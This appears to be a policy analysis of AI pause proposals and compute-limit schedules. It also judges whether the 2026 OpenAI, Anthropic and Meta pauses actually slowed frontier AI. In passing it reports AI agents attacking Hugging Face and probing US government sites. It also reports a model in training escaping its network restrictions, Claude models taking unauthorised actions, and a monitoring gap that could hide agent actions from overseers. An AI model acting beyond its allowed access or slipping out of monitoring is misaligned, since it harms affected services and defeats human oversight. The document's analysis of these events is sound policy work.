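The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban even after both are met. Supporters of a permanent ban and of a temporary one can therefore both accept the wording, which helps explain why the statement attracted what the AI Safety Newsletter calls the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

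Scientific consensus is hard to establish while most of the people who know the newest models work for the companies that build them. The pause advocate Elmore argues in *Pause World* that a pause would help by letting independent researchers catch up, since peer-reviewed studies now often examine models at least a year old. She leaves open whether alignment is possible or whether development must stay below some limit forever.

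Public buy-in is easier to measure, but the statement doesn't specify what percentage is needed or which countries' publics count. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports a poll by the organisers in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. To lift the ban, governments would need a different poll, on whether people accept superintelligence after scientists have declared it safe.

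Scher and colleagues suggest combining several conditions, including a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence are effective and a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years. Of the conditions in these five texts, theirs are probably the most accurate, and inspectors could document a research record. But their agreement bans training the more capable models that researchers would want to test those methods on. The record would come mainly from weaker models, and somebody would still have to judge whether it applies to stronger ones.

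### Raising a compute limit in steps

Suppose an agreement starts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The limit rises tenfold after two years and tenfold again after four, provided a council finds that safety methods have worked on the models trained so far. Research restrictions hold the improvement in training methods to 1.5 times a year. The last column shows how much compute the same result would have taken with the training methods available at the start.

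| Time | Legal limit | Gain from better methods | Equivalent compute with the original methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^24 FLOP | 1 | 1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Just before month 24 | 10^24 FLOP | 2.25 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Month 24 | 10^25 FLOP | 2.25 | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Just before month 48 | 10^25 FLOP | 5.1 | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Month 48 | 10^26 FLOP | 5.1 | 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

After four years, the largest legal training run would match the largest published compute estimate for a model today. Nearly all of the increase happens on two dates that developers know in advance.

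A developer with 1,000 H100s can train a model at the first limit in 29 days. Training at the second limit would take more than nine months on the same chips, so the developer would need 10,000 to finish within a month. It would probably order the other 9,000 during the first half of the second year, for about $280 million at 2025 prices. While it waits, it would use them to serve customers. It would also run many small experiments to predict which design works best at ten times the scale, and store training data generated by its existing models.

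In the last six months before the limit could rise, a developer would have little reason to start another large run under it. It could instead train its new model to just under 10^24 FLOP, save it, and continue training as soon as the limit rises. Its competitors would do the same, so inspectors would see a period without new models, then several much more capable ones at about the same time. Meanwhile, the developers would all be preparing their systems for the council's tests and pressing it for a favourable decision. If the council refused, they would have invested heavily for nothing, and they would press harder next time.

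Finke notes that an agreement may need further restrictions to deal with such preparations. Smaller steps would also help. Sixteen quarterly increases of a third would reach the same final limit, and no one would have reason to buy ten times as many chips for a single date. But the council would have to judge the evidence every three months, before anyone had much experience with the latest models. A drafter could let the council skip steps and require it to test models from each step before approving the next. If the council made a mistake, it could lower the limit for new runs, but the models trained in the meantime would still exist.

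### Permanent by accident, or over too soon

Barnett warned in the 2023 debate that temporary halts can become permanent. Germany suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the measure became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett also thinks a long AI pause might keep being extended, because governments would be less willing to restart development if they expected a larger rebound. He estimates a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions will delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

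Barnett's own examples show that some restrictions end quickly and others last. Scientists' voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1974 ended quickly, as did the 2014 moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, while bans on human cloning have lasted. Few people lose much money because of a cloning ban, but AI companies would lose a great deal from a halt and would have strong reason to campaign for a restart. Barnett also argues that the wealth AI promises would tempt countries to defect, much as tax havens undercut other countries' taxes. A permanent halt is therefore possible but would face constant pressure, and he fears the policing needed to withstand it.

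The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives another reason for a short restriction. He considers what timing would be best for people alive today, who may die before advanced AI can help them. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His calculation leaves out people not yet born, and including them would usually justify a longer delay. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists giving up AI permanently among the ways he thinks a real pause could go wrong.

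A restriction can also end too early, before anyone has learned anything. Six months is hardly enough time to design alignment experiments, run them and let independent researchers repeat them. Even five years could pass without progress if nobody pays for the research or researchers cannot get enough compute. Scher and colleagues add that governments might abandon a working agreement because they fear that somebody else is secretly building superintelligence.

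A restriction that lapses unless the parties renew it is less likely to become permanent, but more likely to end too early, than one that continues until they lift it. A drafter can ease this trade-off by requiring the deciding body to publish each year which evidence is still missing and which experiments could supply it. If the list stayed the same for several years and nobody ran the experiments, governments would know that the restriction was continuing out of habit. If most of the evidence were still missing as the expiry date approached, they would have a specific reason to extend the restriction.

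## Judging whether a pause or slowdown has taken place

The five questions for classifying proposals also apply to events. Who has confirmed an event matters too, because a company can announce a pause that nobody outside the company observes.

### After the 2023 letter

No major developer announced the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute's letter requested in March 2023. The closest any came was in April, when Sam Altman said, as The Verge reported, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was correcting an early version of the letter, which had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and he added that the company was doing other work on top of GPT-4.

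Other companies kept training new models. Google said at its developer conference in May that its next model, Gemini, was still in training, and reported in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Investors also kept funding AI companies. The start-up Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June, and Amazon said in late September that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

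Even so, no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in those six months. Someone who looked only at released models could have concluded that developers had paused, even though Google was training the kind of model covered by the letter's proposed pause.

### OpenAI's pause after the July incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also hit four other services, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI responded with several measures that news reports often merged into one pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes three of them:

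- OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining work case by case.
- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

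OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model, Astra, suggested that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Work that met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until the safeguards were ready. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

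All four measures restricted one company, which was bound only by its own decisions and policy. The two-week stop had a clear length but did not cover all training. OpenAI later described it as a pause in "certain frontier training". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described it much more broadly, as a halt in the development of OpenAI's models.

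The hold on the largest run is closer to a scaling pause, though an uncoordinated one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The delay is hard to calculate because OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold. If it had not, the delay depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have started it, which the company does not say.

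Outsiders also could not check the two-week stop while it lasted, because OpenAI disclosed it only on 18 August, after it had ended. The stop took place around late July. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack examined what the agents had done, not whether training had stopped.

Monitoring, one of the new safeguards, may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring its models takes extra compute equal to about 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. If this applied to all research compute and the total stayed the same, research would get 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 per cent, of the compute it had before. In Gan's model, where pace rises with the square root of research compute, the pace would fall to about 91 per cent. Over a year, the company would lose about a month of progress, twice the loss from a complete two-week stop. This estimate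 is too high, since not all research compute is inference, but a lasting reduction in pace can matter more than a short, well-publicised pause.

### OpenAI's wider pause in September

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training on a search task found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company said it then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It also said it would not resume training the model involved.

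OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, the same day it disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The Associated Press linked the pause to those earlier incidents. In its own report, OpenAI linked it to the gap of 20 September. OpenAI's explanation is the better guide because the exit condition refers to that gap. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company would wait until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own defences).

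This was a fairly precise exit condition, but OpenAI wrote it, ran the tests and judged the results. The company resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which runs from 20 September. The public knew about the pause for the last six of those days. For three weeks after training resumed, anyone who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause was still in force.

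The announced measures were wider in scope than those in the summer and came close to a full pause at a single company. But the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference, so it is unclear whether pre-training ever stopped. The measures did not cover smaller models, research on algorithms that needs no frontier model, or buying chips.

OpenAI's stop to inference seems to have had at least one exception. Micah Carroll, a safety lead at OpenAI, wrote during the pause that all inference for the most capable models remained stopped. But OpenAI says its red-teaming agents ran on its "most cyber-capable models", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Either OpenAI exempted this work or it did not count those models among its most capable. An exemption would be sensible, because the work was meant to make training safer,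 but a full pause needs to define it in advance.

The red-teaming is some evidence that OpenAI used the time. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that could give models a path to the internet. OpenAI says it fixed them, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

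Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have confirmed that this was enough to restart. On 22 October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Much of the evidence still depended on OpenAI's word, although the review does not show that the restart was premature.

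### What Anthropic suspended

Anthropic also had incidents that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems because a contractor had set up a test environment incorrectly. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, where the model took unauthorised actions.

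Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but the company's measures were narrower. It suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, and halted outside cyber evaluations. A developer that suspends its riskiest environments can keep training the same model in the others.

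Halting the evaluations prevented further accidents during testing but did not restrain capability. During the halt, outside testers could learn less about what the models could do. If training continues while testing is stopped, a company can end up with a stronger model and less information about it.

Two weeks before Anthropic disclosed these measures, it had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) therefore described OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging publicly. However, both companies had stopped some training that summer, and the stops may have overlapped. This was not a coordinated scaling pause, because neither company had promised to wait for the other.

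There was also no outside confirmation yet when Anthropic prepared to restart its testing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company was still planning an independent review with METR, while OpenAI had already published an independent review of its own incident. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, which might delay products but would not necessarily slow the researchers who make models more capable.

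Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks is a scaling pause by one company, because it delays the start of a large training run. The announcement did not say what conditions would end the pause.

### Models that companies held back

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The two statements are consistent because a company can postpone a launch while training at its usual speed.

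OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was also about release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 28 September that the company had dropped a public release planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had already trained the model, so whether shelving it slowed research depends on whether OpenAI's staff and agents could use it internally, which is not clear from the announcement.

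OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes both the company's training pauses and the shelved release as "pacing". It says the company's new requirements slow the pace of model releases. This claim is narrower and easier to support than a claim that they slow the growth of frontier capability.

The table gives a verdict on each company measure. In every case the company acted alone and was free to change its mind.

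| Event | What stopped | When it ended | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run; some work on Astra | After two weeks; 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's statements, mostly afterwards | Partial pause |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 1 October | OpenAI's statements | Short pause, close to a full one |
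| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments; outside cyber evaluations | After several weeks | Anthropic's statements | Partial pause |
| Anthropic, next model | Start of pre-training | After at least six weeks | Anthropic's statements | Scaling pause by one company |
| Meta, Muse | A launch | No end date given | Zuckerberg's statement | Delayed release |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned public release | No end date given | Press report, later OpenAI's statement | Cancelled release |

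### What a slowdown would look like in the data

None of these verdicts settles whether frontier capability rose more slowly, but the Epoch Capabilities Index is one way to test this. The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's estimates of recent growth in the best score are about 14 to 15 points a year, so the index showed no slowdown up to September 2026.

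The index could hardly have shown an 11-day pause. The frontier rises by 14.5 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month, so stopping all frontier development worldwide for 11 days would have left the index about 0.4 points lower than otherwise. Two editions of Epoch AI's tables differ by that much in their scores for one older model, OpenAI's o1. Even a six-week worldwide stop would leave the index only about 1.7 points lower.

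A lasting slowdown would eventually become visible. The best score changes only when someone releases a better model, and that model can score somewhat above or below the trend, so a small shortfall could be chance. The table shows how long different slowdowns would take to produce a shortfall of 4 points, which is treated here as too large to be chance. That threshold is an assumption for illustration, not Epoch AI's estimate of its error.

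| Pace compared with the trend | Points a year | Shortfall after three months | Shortfall after one year | Time until the shortfall reaches 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths | 13.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 33 months |
| Three-quarters | 10.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 13 months |
| Half | 7.3 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 7 months |
| Complete stop | 0 | 3.6 | 14.5 | 3 months |

A few months of data could reveal a complete stop but not a cut to half speed, and a modest slowdown could stay hidden for years. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the index had grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. That change is nearly as large as a halving, though in the other direction, and the analysis covered about 20 months of data after it began.

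Waiting for more data solves only part of the problem. Epoch AI mostly scores models after their release, so a halt in training may not affect the index until months later, while a shelved release affects it immediately, even if training never slowed. The best score can also come from any company, so a rival's new model can hide a pause at OpenAI. Conversely, a gap of several months between leading models may only be a coincidence of release dates, as it was after the 2023 letter.

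The index also does not determine which baseline to use when measuring a slowdown. A steady 15 points a year would be a large slowdown if automated research would otherwise have raised the pace to 25, but no one can confirm that forecast from the scores.

Tests of a single skill also stop measuring progress once a model reaches the maximum score. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so flat results from its successors would not be evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI also built a version with newer flaws, though it did so because it was concerned that the model might have seen the older ones in training.

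Internal company records would provide much better evidence by showing when each large run started and stopped, how much compute went to capability research, and how unreleased models scored. Embedded evaluators could confirm some of this if their assignments included it. Several companies interrupted parts of their work in 2026, but without such records, nobody has shown that frontier AI advanced more slowly as a result.

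### What governments did

President Trump rejected a slowdown while OpenAI's September pause was still in force. He told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". According to the Los Angeles Times, he said others wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. No government rule therefore required OpenAI's pause, and the president's position gave its competitors no reason to expect one.

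On 29 September, two days before OpenAI resumed training, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

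The accord does not limit compute, capability, research or releases, so it fits none of the four options. A company could comply fully and still train at any speed. The accord's auditors could become useful for a later restriction if companies let them see training records and publish their findings.

Shortly before Trump's remark about brakes, he and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. On 25 September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to Reuters. An incident channel could carry the notice needed for a triggered pause between countries, but neither government promised to stop anything on receiving one.

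According to reports in early October, neither the accord nor the dialogue set a compute cap or any other joint limit on development. Companies were still calling for rules in the autumn. In its assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic supported a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing. When Amodei and OpenAI published their plans at the end of November, speed limits and capability thresholds were still proposals.
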